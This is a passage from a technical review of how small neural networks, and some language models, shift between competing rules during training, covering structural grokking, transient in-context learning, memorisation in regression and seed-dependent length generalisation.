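| The cat that doesn't purr does sleep. | Doesn't the cat that purr does sleep? | Does the cat that doesn't purr sleep? |
| The dog near the gate barked. | The dog near the gate barks. | The same |
| The dog near the gates barked. | The dog near the gates bark. | The dog near the gates barks. |

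The first and third sentences are ambiguous inputs, and the other two are disambiguating. Training and ordinary held-out tests use only ambiguous inputs. The off-distribution test uses only disambiguating inputs and counts the hierarchical answer as correct, so a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0. For questions, researchers usually check only the first word. Guessing among the four possible auxiliaries would score about 25 per cent, so a score of 0 suggests that the network is following a consistent rule.

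In half of the examples in the standard question-formation data, the network only has to copy a statement. These examples can include sentences like the one about the cat that doesn't purr, because copying doesn't involve choosing an auxiliary to move. The network therefore trains on copying such sentences but never on turning them into questions.

The tasks come from a debate about how children learn grammar. Children consistently form questions by the hierarchical rule, although they have probably heard few sentences that rule out the linear one (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*). Noam Chomsky argued that people must therefore have an inborn bias towards hierarchical grammar. Some linguists dispute that sentences ruling out the linear rule are rare.

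### Structural grokking

Early experiments suggested that ordinary transformers lacked this bias. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that this was partly because the experimenters had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with between 2 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each depth. Accuracy on disambiguating sentences kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. When earlier studies would have stopped, the average was below 40 per cent for questions and below 50 per cent for tense. With longer training it reached about 80 per cent, and several seeds came close to 100.

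Murty and colleagues called this structural grokking. The earlier studies had used the held-out score to decide when to stop training, but that score was already at its ceiling and could not show which rule a network followed.

Depth also affected the outcome, with most seeds learning the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths and very shallow or very deep networks rarely or never learning it. The published curves average ten seeds, so they could rise steadily even if individual runs jumped back and forth.

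### Both rules in one network

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) looked for the two rules inside a single network. The network, trained to form questions, had 48 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The researchers left its weights unchanged and searched for sets of heads to switch off.

At step 15,000, the full network scored 30 per cent on disambiguating questions. One search used 100 of these questions to find heads that answered them correctly, and the heads it kept scored 100 per cent. A second search, for heads that fitted the training data but got the disambiguating questions wrong, found a set that scored 0 per cent on those questions and 100 per cent on familiar ones. The same searches failed on networks with random weights, so searching alone could not have created the rules.

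Ahuja and colleagues repeated the searches every 1,000 steps. They found a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5 per cent. Both subnetworks therefore existed before the full network came to behave more hierarchically, and both remained for most of the rest of training, even as its behaviour changed.

The linear rule seems to persist because the training data is ambiguous. When the researchers added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the original 100,000, the full network learned the hierarchical rule within a few thousand steps and kept it. They then tried 128 search settings and found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

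Not every network divides into two subnetworks. In networks with one attention head per layer, the searches on average found neither rule, yet the full networks averaged about 70 per cent on disambiguating questions.

The training objective also affected whether networks generalised hierarchically. Networks that learned to predict every word of the input and output did so on all five tasks that Ahuja and colleagues tried, but networks trained with four other objectives, such as predicting only the output, often did not. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler explanation of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary.

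### Fifty runs on the same data

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) object that this account does not explain why the hierarchical rule comes late or why some seeds never settle on it. They trained 50 seeds on each of their main datasets for 300,000 steps, using six-layer transformers for questions and four-layer transformers for tense. Every run reached 100 per cent accuracy on the ordinary held-out test, and both accuracy and training loss were stable and nearly identical across seeds.

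On the original question-formation data, accuracy on disambiguating sentences fell to 0 per cent in every run around the time the training loss levelled off, which means that every network was following the linear rule. Accuracy then rose to 100 per cent and stayed there in some runs, while in others it swung widely, sometimes until the end of training, even though the learning rate was falling throughout.

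A run that goes from 0 to 100 per cent is a complete mechanism swap. The network's first word changes on every disambiguating question in the test, while its score on familiar questions is perfect before and after. The earlier evidence shows this less directly, because the BERT runs differed from one another at the end of training, and the networks that learned modular addition changed their answers to ordinary held-out examples.

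To measure how unsteady a run was, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation,

TV = (1/n) · Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|,

where Aₜ is off-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t and n is the number of changes. If a run scores 0, 60, 20 and 100 per cent at four checkpoints, the changes are 60, 40 and 80 points, and the total variation is 180/3 = 60 points. A run that scores 0, 0, 100 and 100 has only one change, and its total variation is about 33 points.

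A run can have a low value even if a swap took place. Over 300,000 steps there are about 150 changes between checkpoints, so a single clean swap from 0 to 100 per cent adds only 100/150, or about 0.7 points. Ten complete reversals would add about 7. The measure therefore distinguishes runs that settle from runs that oscillate, but it barely distinguishes a run that swapped once from one that never swapped.

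Qin and colleagues then plotted each run's total variation against its final accuracy for five mixtures of training data. In every mixture, the stable runs ended with about 0 or 100 per cent accuracy. The less stable a run was, the further its final accuracy tended to be from either extreme. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret as swaps, because a network that scores 50 per cent is applying different rules to different sentences, or no consistent rule.

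Weight decay probably does not drive these changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 question-formation networks by the same procedure, which they describe as having no weight decay. All 79 had perfect on-distribution accuracy but still separated into a linear cluster and a hierarchical one.

### Center-embedded sentences

The copied sentences strongly influenced which rule the model ended up using. A center-embedded sentence has a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep". A right-branching sentence has the clause at the end, as in "The cat does chase the birds that do sing".

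Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the sentences to be copied. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when there were no sentences to copy or only right-branching ones, but the networks strongly tended to learn it when all the copied sentences were center-embedded. The copying examples never show how to turn a center-embedded sentence into a question, so their influence must be indirect.

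The proposed explanation is that center-embedding makes word order a poor guide to the next word. In a right-branching sentence, a verb usually follows its subject closely, so a network can predict it from the previous word or two. In a center-embedded sentence, the distance varies, so the network has to keep track of one subject while it processes another verb. A network that represents grammatical structure to do this can also use it to form questions.

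Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Networks were significantly less likely to generalise hierarchically when 1 per cent of the copied sentences were right-branching and the rest center-embedded than when all were center-embedded. With 99 per cent right-branching sentences, networks reliably learned the linear rule. When all the sentences were right-branching, accuracy rose from 0 to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, so the networks had apparently learned neither rule.

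Between these extremes, more runs were unstable. When 10 per cent of the copied sentences were right-branching, even the runs that settled differed in which of the two rules they learned. Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Where one part dominates, a network learns the rule that part favours without a long transition.

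In tense inflection, center-embedded sentences can be ambiguous, so the task gave similar results without any copying. In "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", the subject and the nearest noun are both plural, so agreement with either gives "are". When 5 per cent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching sentences where the two rules give different answers. As the share rose towards 50 per cent, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of sentence.

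### The number of sentence structures

Stability also depended on how varied the copied sentences were. Qin and colleagues measured this variety by counting distinct syntax trees, which are diagrams of how a sentence's words group into phrases. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. The researchers kept the number of copied sentences at 50,000, all center-embedded, and varied the number of trees.

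| Distinct syntax trees | Accuracy during training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 5 | Stable | Memorised structures, no general rule |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable | Differs between seeds |
| About 50 or more | Stable in most runs | Hierarchical rule |

Networks in the first group treated familiar structures differently from unfamiliar ones. After training with a single tree, a network applied the hierarchical rule to questions with the same or nearly the same structure, but its accuracy fell to chance as the structures became less similar. A network can therefore have a stable off-distribution score without having learned a general rule.

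The same three regimes appeared when the data favoured the linear rule. Qin and colleagues used copied sentences that were 99 per cent right-branching and varied the number of trees only among the remaining 1 per cent. With enough variety in that 1 per cent, the networks settled on the linear rule. Variety therefore made networks settle on a rule, though not always the intended one.

### The choice of checkpoint

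In an unstable run, the rule a network appears to follow depends on when training stops. Two checkpoints 2,000 steps apart can have the same training loss and perfect held-out scores but give different answers to many disambiguating sentences. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out score doesn't solve this problem, because all the late checkpoints tie.

Testing one checkpoint off-distribution is also weak evidence about the next one. An accuracy of 100 per cent at step 200,000 would be good reason to trust that checkpoint on sentences like those in the test, but less reason to trust the checkpoint at step 210,000, especially if the training data mixed sentences that favour different rules. A series of stable scores would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because every run on the original data first settled on the linear rule, and those that later reached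 100 per cent switched away from it.

Li and colleagues studied a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's, in which a network can either count brackets or check their nesting. On unfamiliar sequences, some one-layer networks followed neither rule and instead accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar sequences, because it would have wrongly accepted half of the incorrect ones, and their accuracy there was at least 99 per cent.

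Li and colleagues suggest that this rule was left over from early training and the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All the networks that ended this way had trained without weight decay, which fits the idea that weight decay removes such leftovers. Some one-layer networks that eventually counted brackets also seem to have used the first bracket earlier in training. The evidence for this earlier phase is weaker, because the researchers could check individual answers at only five checkpoints and inferred the rest from overall accuracy.

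### Larger models and natural language

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once. Their networks have roughly 20 million parameters, and their sentences come from a simple artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words and symbols.

Longer training did not remove the split between rules in six-layer networks, the size that Qin and colleagues had used for questions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting on question formation for 600,000 steps, twice as long as before. When 90 per cent of the copied sentences were center-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent accuracy, and few reached 100. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The deeper networks therefore applied a rule more consistently, but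 which rule they applied varied between seeds. The split also appeared in the loss, so it is not an effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

The architecture can also affect which rule a network learns. DuSell and Cotterell added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, to several kinds of network. A stack suits nested clauses because the last clause to open is the first to close. Transformers with one version of the stack generalised best on several of the grammar tasks. The study did not examine whether networks keep the rule they learn.

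The closest test of the same rules in large language models did not track the models during training. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave models such as GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 up to eight examples that fit all the competing rules, then asked them to transform new sentences. Most models did well on sentences where the rules agree, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences where the rules give different answers. The variation depended less on model size than on training data and methods, and models trained on more computer code tended to do better.

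That study also compared successive stages of training. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did at least as well on ambiguous sentences as the other GPT-3.5 models. But it did consistently worse on disambiguating sentences than text-davinci-002, which was instead fine-tuned on human-labelled examples. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The two models may have differed in other ways, and each test used only 100 sentences.

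Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoints from throughout the training of seven models. The models had 150 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Japanese, English and computer code. Many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong answers late in training. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points for its average score across all tasks, but 2.9 points for its score on multiple-choice questions. Instability, calculated with a measure much like total variation, did not consistently decrease with model size. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made the scores steadier.

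This shows that individual answers can be unstable in models of practical size while the overall score barely changes. It does not show that rules are competing, because a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability may switch between them after a tiny change in its weights, with no change in how it reaches either. Testing for a swap would require questions to which two known rules give different answers, but Nishida and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks.

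Unlike the artificial data, natural text also contains sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", on which the linear rule for verbs fails. A model that returned to that rule would make slightly worse predictions on its own training text, which should make this particular swap less likely. The increase in loss could still be hard to see. Muckatira and colleagues found that overall training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical abilities improved at different times, so they could not tell from the loss when a model learned each one.

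## In-context learning that gives way to answers stored in the weights

In the grammar experiments, researchers mostly inferred a network's rule from its answers. In a simpler task, they have also traced a swap to a change in one of the network's two layers.

In-context learning means working out an answer from examples in the input, without changing the weights. If a prompt includes the sentences "a dax is red" and "a wug is blue", a language model can give the colour of a dax even if it never met the word in training. In-weights learning stores the answer in the weights during training, so the model needs no examples. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained networks that first learned in context, then lost this ability as a hybrid of the two strategies replaced it. The hybrid recalls a stored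 answer, but only if that answer appears in the context.

### The flipped-label test

The task uses 12,800 classes of handwritten character, each with 20 drawings and a label that stays the same throughout training. A training sequence contains two labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, the query, which belongs to the same class as one of the first two. The network can copy the label of the matching drawing or recall the character's fixed label. Either strategy solves every training sequence, so these sequences are all ambiguous inputs.

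The researchers used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. They tested it on four kinds of sequence that never occur in training. In the examples below, characters X, Y, V and W have the labels 24, 25, 30 and 31 in training, and the query is always X.

| Sequence | Context | In-context learning | Hybrid | Pure in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X is 24, Y is 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
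| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | Guesses | Guesses |
| Label only | V is 24, W is 31 | Guesses | 24 | 24 |
| No help | V is 30, W is 31 | Fails | Fails | 24 |
| Flipped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The flipped-label test counts the label in the context as correct, so a network that relies entirely on in-context learning scores 1 and one that relies entirely on the hybrid strategy scores 0. The new-label and label-only tests measure whether each strategy is present, whereas the flipped-label test measures which one determines the output when both are present.

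Early in training, the flipped-label score rose to a peak, and in-context learning dominated. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid. The score fell below 0.5 and eventually reached 0. By the end, the network scored 98.7 per cent on the label-only test. Even in a run 16 times as long, it got only about 0.08 per cent of the no-help sequences right, so it had learned almost no pure in-weights strategy. Changing the random seed altered the timing of these events but not their order, unlike in the grammar tasks, where networks trained from different seeds ended with different rules.

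### The training loss during the swap

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), an earlier study of larger networks, has the clearest record of the training loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on a similar task with 1,600 classes. Accuracy on the training sequences was 100 per cent, and the training loss kept falling while in-context learning faded. Previous experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

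The strategies are therefore equal in accuracy but probably not in loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that attention is too imprecise to match the query perfectly to a drawing in the context, which leaves some loss that stored answers can remove. A developer watching the training curves would see only slow improvement while the network lost the ability to use new labels.

### A shared second layer

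Each sequence has five positions: a drawing, its label, another drawing, its label, and the query. During in-context learning, first-layer heads at each label attend to the previous position and add information about the drawing to the label. Second-layer heads then attend from the query to the label whose drawing matches it, and copy that label to the output. Researchers call this mechanism an induction circuit.

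As the hybrid takes over, the first-layer heads at each label shift their attention from the previous position to the label itself. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues believe that these heads now supply a typical picture of the character that had this label in training, although they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads still attend to the label that best fits the query and copy it, but the fit now depends on what the network has stored in its weights rather than on the drawing beside the label.

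The researchers tested this by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. That second layer could therefore still support in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and used later versions of the second, the network's behaviour stopped changing. This is strong evidence that the first layer caused the swap, because changing that layer alone was enough to change the network's strategy.

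### Why in-context learning appears first

The shared second layer partly explains why training produces in-context learning at all, even though the hybrid later replaces it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve, and it struggled to learn. A network that started with the second layer from the end of the ordinary run learned quickly.

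That layer might have kept traces of the earlier in-context learning, so the researchers also trained a network on label-only sequences, where in-context learning is useless. Second layers taken from that run between about 10 million and 32 million sequences still enabled a new network to learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid had fully formed, returning to ordinary training data no longer produced in-context learning. The hybrid did not need in-context learning in the same way. It developed at about the usual pace even when the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position.

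They summarise this mixture of help and rivalry in a small mathematical model with the loss

L = (L₁ + μ)·L₂ + α·C.

L₁ and L₂ measure how far in-context learning and the hybrid are from perfect. C is a penalty for having the separate parts of both strategies at once, and α sets its strength. The strategies share some weights, just as they share the second layer in the real network. In-context learning also needs 20 weights of its own, while the hybrid needs 160, so in-context learning forms faster.

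Perfect in-context learning reduces L₁ to 0 but leaves a loss of μ·L₂, which only a perfect hybrid removes. In the simulations, in-context learning appeared and then faded when μ was 0.1. When μ was 0, the faster strategy already reached the lowest possible loss and did not fade.

This suggested a change to the data. The context normally contains a different drawing of the query's character, so the match is inexact. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted, with a flipped-label score that approached 1. The same change worked in a 12-layer network, whose score showed no sign of falling, although in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison network either. Every training example still fitted both strategies, as in Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment.

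### General and memorised solutions in regression

A similar change occurs when networks learn regression in context. Each sequence contains 16 examples of the form y = t·x plus noise, where x and t are lists of eight numbers. The task t stays the same within a sequence, and the network has to infer it from the examples so far to predict the next y. During training, t always comes from a fixed set of M tasks.

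The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates t from the examples alone, with a slight pull towards zero. The memorising solution averages the M training tasks, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples well. Suppose that x and t are single numbers, the training tasks are t = 1 and t = 3, and a new task has t = 2.4. If the noise variance is 0.125 and the only example is x = 1, y = 2.4, ridge regression estimates 2.4/1.125, or about 2.13, while the memorising solution estimates almost exactly 3. After 16 such examples, ridge regression reaches 2.38 but the memorising solution remains at 3.

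Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of up to 32,768 tasks and on an unlimited supply of tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks approached the memorising solution. This error was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. With 362 tasks or more, the networks settled near ridge regression and stayed there until training ended at step 150,000.

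No predictor does better on average than the memorising solution when t comes from the training set. Carroll and colleagues use the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in singular learning theory to explain why networks approach ridge regression first. As the number of tasks grew, the memorising solution's local learning coefficient rose above that of ridge regression at around the number where the detour began. But the theory also predicts that networks should always leave ridge regression eventually, and the researchers could not establish why those trained on many tasks never did.

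*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported the same pattern in transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. With 128 chains, the error on both training chains and new chains dropped at about step 600, and then only the error on new chains rose again. The researchers described each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of four algorithms. Two estimated symbol frequencies or transitions from the context alone, and the other two used the context to look up chains from training.

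In one setting, the mixture changed considerably while the error on familiar chains, essentially the training loss, changed smoothly. Park and colleagues also calculated the mixture weights from familiar sequences alone and used them to predict the rise and fall in performance on new chains. This works because the algorithms give slightly different probabilities even on familiar sequences. It would fail for two rules that give identical outputs on familiar inputs, such as the shape and colour rules.

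### Whether the change is always a swap

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, dispute the idea that transience requires two competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so cannot form new circuits. It still learned to handle new regression tasks, and their theory predicts that it loses this ability with more data. In experiments, networks with fixed random features also gained the ability and then lost it.

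In this analysis, the model learns the memorising solution piece by piece. It first predicts from the average training task. It then adds a term that responds to the examples in the context, and at this point it approximates ridge regression, which is the general solution. Later terms reflect finer statistics of the training tasks and complete the memorising solution by pulling the model's estimates towards the nearest training task.

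Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks. They altered the tasks to remove kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how often extreme values occur. Transformers trained on the altered tasks kept the general solution throughout training, while those trained on the same number of ordinary tasks began to memorise. The number of tasks alone therefore cannot determine when memorising begins.

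If they are right, the change in the regression task is better described as a refinement of one computation than as a swap. Their account is less convincing for the character task, which their theory does not cover. In that task, the first-layer heads change what they attend to, and the network's answers to flipped labels reverse.

### The opposite direction to grokking

Unlike grokking, these changes move a network from a method that works with new labels or tasks to one that relies on the ones stored in its weights. More training therefore does not reliably produce the more general mechanism.

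Weight decay may explain part of the difference. When Singh, Chan and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, in-context learning no longer faded within the time they tested. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than stored answers do, much as the general rule does in modular addition. But a stronger penalty made in-context learning fade again. Carroll and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, so their results don't show whether it would also have preserved ridge regression.

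Larger models did not consistently preserve in-context learning. In the character task, deeper networks lost it at about the same rate as shallower ones, while wider networks lost it more slowly. But Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it inferred transitions from the context alone, probably because it could memorise chains more easily.

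### Evidence from language models

No study has shown a large language model losing in-context learning during pretraining as these small networks do. Singh, Chan and colleagues point out that natural language has many different words, most of them rare, and that both properties delayed the loss of in-context learning in their experiments. They warn that developers might not notice a gradual decline unless they tested for it.

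*Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports the closest result from pretraining on natural text. It examined whether models like BERT inferred a word's part of speech from its context or recalled it. In-context learning that relies on sentence structure fell to chance after relatively few steps, while another form declined much more slowly. Because the paper relied on probes, this is weaker evidence of a swap than a reversal in the models' answers would be.

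*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 checkpoints from each of several language models with up to 12 billion parameters. It used examples with random labels to measure how well a model recognises a task it already knows, and examples with arbitrary symbols as labels to measure how well it learns a new one. The two abilities often changed in opposite directions between checkpoints, in some models more than half the time. But two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also do so about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the abilities compete. With correct labels, in-context learning was best at the end of training, which counts against a general decline.

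*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that as more of the labels in the prompt were flipped, many large, fully trained language models became less accurate because they followed the examples. Small models were less affected. This compares models of different sizes, but evidence of a swap would require the same test at successive checkpoints of one model.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence of a reversal. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked language models during instruction fine-tuning. When the context contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, the model's reliance on the context first rose and then fell. Fine-tuning examples in which the context agrees with stored knowledge are ambiguous, since a model can answer them from either source. However, the result concerns facts in the context, and a model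 that ignores a contradictory fact may still be able to learn a new task from in-context examples.

Fine-tuning data probably influence whether a model relies on its context or on knowledge stored in its weights. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common fine-tuning datasets required the context, and suggested that models therefore learn to rely less on the user's text. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples with context relied more on it and less on stored knowledge.

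In the synthetic pretraining experiments of *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), the opposite happened on some tasks. Models trained with more examples in the context relied on them more and did not store the underlying rule. When the examples contradicted the rule, accuracy on those tasks approached chance. Arithmetic modulo 10 showed no such effect, so the outcome depended on whether a task was easier to solve from the examples than by learning its rule.

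## Length and compositional generalization across seeds and training time

Networks can also change their answers to inputs that are longer than any in training, or that combine familiar parts in new ways, while their scores on familiar inputs stay the same. Length generalisation is the ability to handle longer inputs. A network that has learned to add numbers of up to 40 digits has this ability if it can also add 100-digit numbers. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) gives the example of a person who knows what "to run" and "slowly" mean and so understands "to run slowly" without having heard it before.

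Length and compositional generalization tests are easy to score because everyone agrees on the right answer. They are harder to interpret than tests with red squares or flipped labels, where each candidate rule predicts a particular answer. A network that starts getting 100-digit sums wrong may have changed its rule, or it may be following the same rule less accurately.

### Adding numbers longer than those in training

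In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so that the network could carry as people do, and added letters to mark which digits have the same place value. The best network got over 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right, a record for this kind of model in 2024. The paper is now more useful for its comparison of training runs than as a measure of what AI can do.

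Ten runs used the same data in the same order but started from different weights. All reached a training loss near zero within 10,000 steps and added new numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. A second experiment combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Changing only the data order could produce large differences in accuracy, although some initial weights gave similar results with every order. Using a model with about ten times as many parameters did not noticeably reduce the variation.

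Strict scoring exaggerates some of these differences, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors in different digits are independent, a network that gets 0.1 per cent of digits wrong will get about 90 per cent of 100-digit answers right, and one that gets 1 per cent wrong will get only 37 per cent right. Except in two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90 per cent of wrong answers had a single wrong digit. So most of the networks had probably learned a largely correct procedure and differed in how reliably they carried it out.

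A network can score zero because one part of a mostly correct computation is faulty. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) cites an experiment in which networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on sequences of up to 26 actions got none of the longer ones right. When the experimenters supplied the correct length of each answer, the networks got 76 per cent right. They mostly chose the right actions but had tied stopping to positions seen in training.

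### Networks that fail on different inputs

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that networks can learn different rules in different training runs. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks that differed only in the random seed. The network had to replace each input symbol with three output symbols from a set specific to that input symbol. Each training input had 5 to 10 symbols, all different.

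| Test inputs | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 99.73 per cent | 99.85 per cent | 99.88 per cent |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70 per cent | 86.67 per cent | 99.85 per cent |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 32.80 per cent | 64.36 per cent | 96.35 per cent |
| 11 to 15 symbols | 0.15 per cent | 32.09 per cent | 97.60 per cent |

Across all 50 networks in Weber and colleagues' study, scores on long inputs and scores on inputs with repeated symbols had a correlation of −0.71. The network that did best on long inputs did worst on repeated symbols, while the one that did worst on long inputs got 98.55 per cent of the inputs with repeated symbols right. Differences in overall reliability would have produced a positive correlation, so the networks had probably picked up different regularities from the training data, such as the usual length of an input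 or the absence of repeats. Weber and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal workings to check this. Good performance on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore not a reason to expect it on another.

### Why an average over seeds can mislead

In the study that found a split between grammar rules, Zhao and colleagues also tested length generalisation. For each model size, they trained 200 networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They also trained 250 networks per size to count from one number to another, with sequences of length up to 30 in training and 60 in the test. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer inputs and one with low accuracy.

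To check whether strict scoring had created the groups, the researchers took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This measure changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, so it has no threshold that could split similar networks into two groups. The addition networks still formed two groups. In counting, the failing networks were more spread out, but a separate cluster was still visible at the sizes where the split in accuracy was strongest.

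When there are two groups, the average accuracy is

p·s + (1 − p)·f,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and s and f are the average accuracies of the successful and failed runs. If s is 95 per cent, f is 5 per cent and p is 0.5, the average is 50 per cent, although no network scores anywhere near that. If a larger model raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, the average rises from 32 to 59 per cent, even though successful runs are no more accurate than before.

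In the counting task, making a four-layer network wider first lowered the average accuracy and then raised it. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the overall average dipped because fewer runs succeeded. A small sample can hide the split between successful and failed runs. If half of all runs succeed, three seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time.

Two designs can also have similar average accuracy but differ greatly in how much their results vary across seeds. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained recurrent networks to keep a running total modulo 5 over sequences of up to 40 numbers. At length 80, the basic design averaged 69.2 per cent over seven seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. A version with an extra attention component in its top layer averaged 70.8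 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

Switching the component off after training left the average at 70.6 per cent, so the component had mainly influenced what the rest of the network learned. In networks with the component in the bottom layer, switching it off cut accuracy from 62.6 to 22.6 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is direct evidence that the two designs depended on the component to different degrees, which would not have been clear from their accuracy alone.

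Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They used 80 seeds to replace part of its last layers with random weights, then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The training loss showed no such split. With a model three times as large, every run learned the format. Because the training data included such questions, the result provides little evidence about off-distribution behaviour.

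All these results compare separate networks, so none of them shows a swap.

### Unstable accuracy within one run

Zhou and colleagues also compared their networks' accuracy on 30-digit sums and on much longer ones throughout training. Accuracy on 90-digit sums mostly rose steadily with the best method of representing digit positions. With other methods it fluctuated, and it sometimes surged while accuracy on 30-digit sums stayed the same. The surges resemble structural grokking, but the researchers measured only accuracy and did not trace what had changed inside the networks.

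Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, came closer to measuring a change of mechanism. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two simpler tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but some of those also trained on the simpler tasks could add numbers of up to 32 digits. Training them to copy the first number at these lengths did not help, so training on longer inputs was not enough by itself.

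Accuracy on sums of 1 to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated considerably between checkpoints, and accuracy on longer sums remained low.

The researchers also tested whether the internal computation changed, using a related pair of tasks, addition and subtraction, with longer numbers for subtraction. They replaced the output of each of the network's 36 attention heads with its average value and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. The two tasks tended to depend on the same heads at checkpoints where addition extended to longer numbers, and shared fewer heads at checkpoints where it did not. Results were similar for tasks on strings of letters, but not for an unrelated pair of tasks.

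This is the best evidence in these experiments that a change of mechanism accompanies a change in extrapolation, but it is only a correlation. Part of that correlation could come from how the importance of heads was measured, if the measure included long sums. A network that gets most long sums wrong has little accuracy to lose on them, so none of its heads will appear important for them. A stronger test would transfer the relevant heads from a successful checkpoint to a failing one and check whether accuracy on long sums recovers, much as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did with whole layers.

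### Longer training and worse extrapolation

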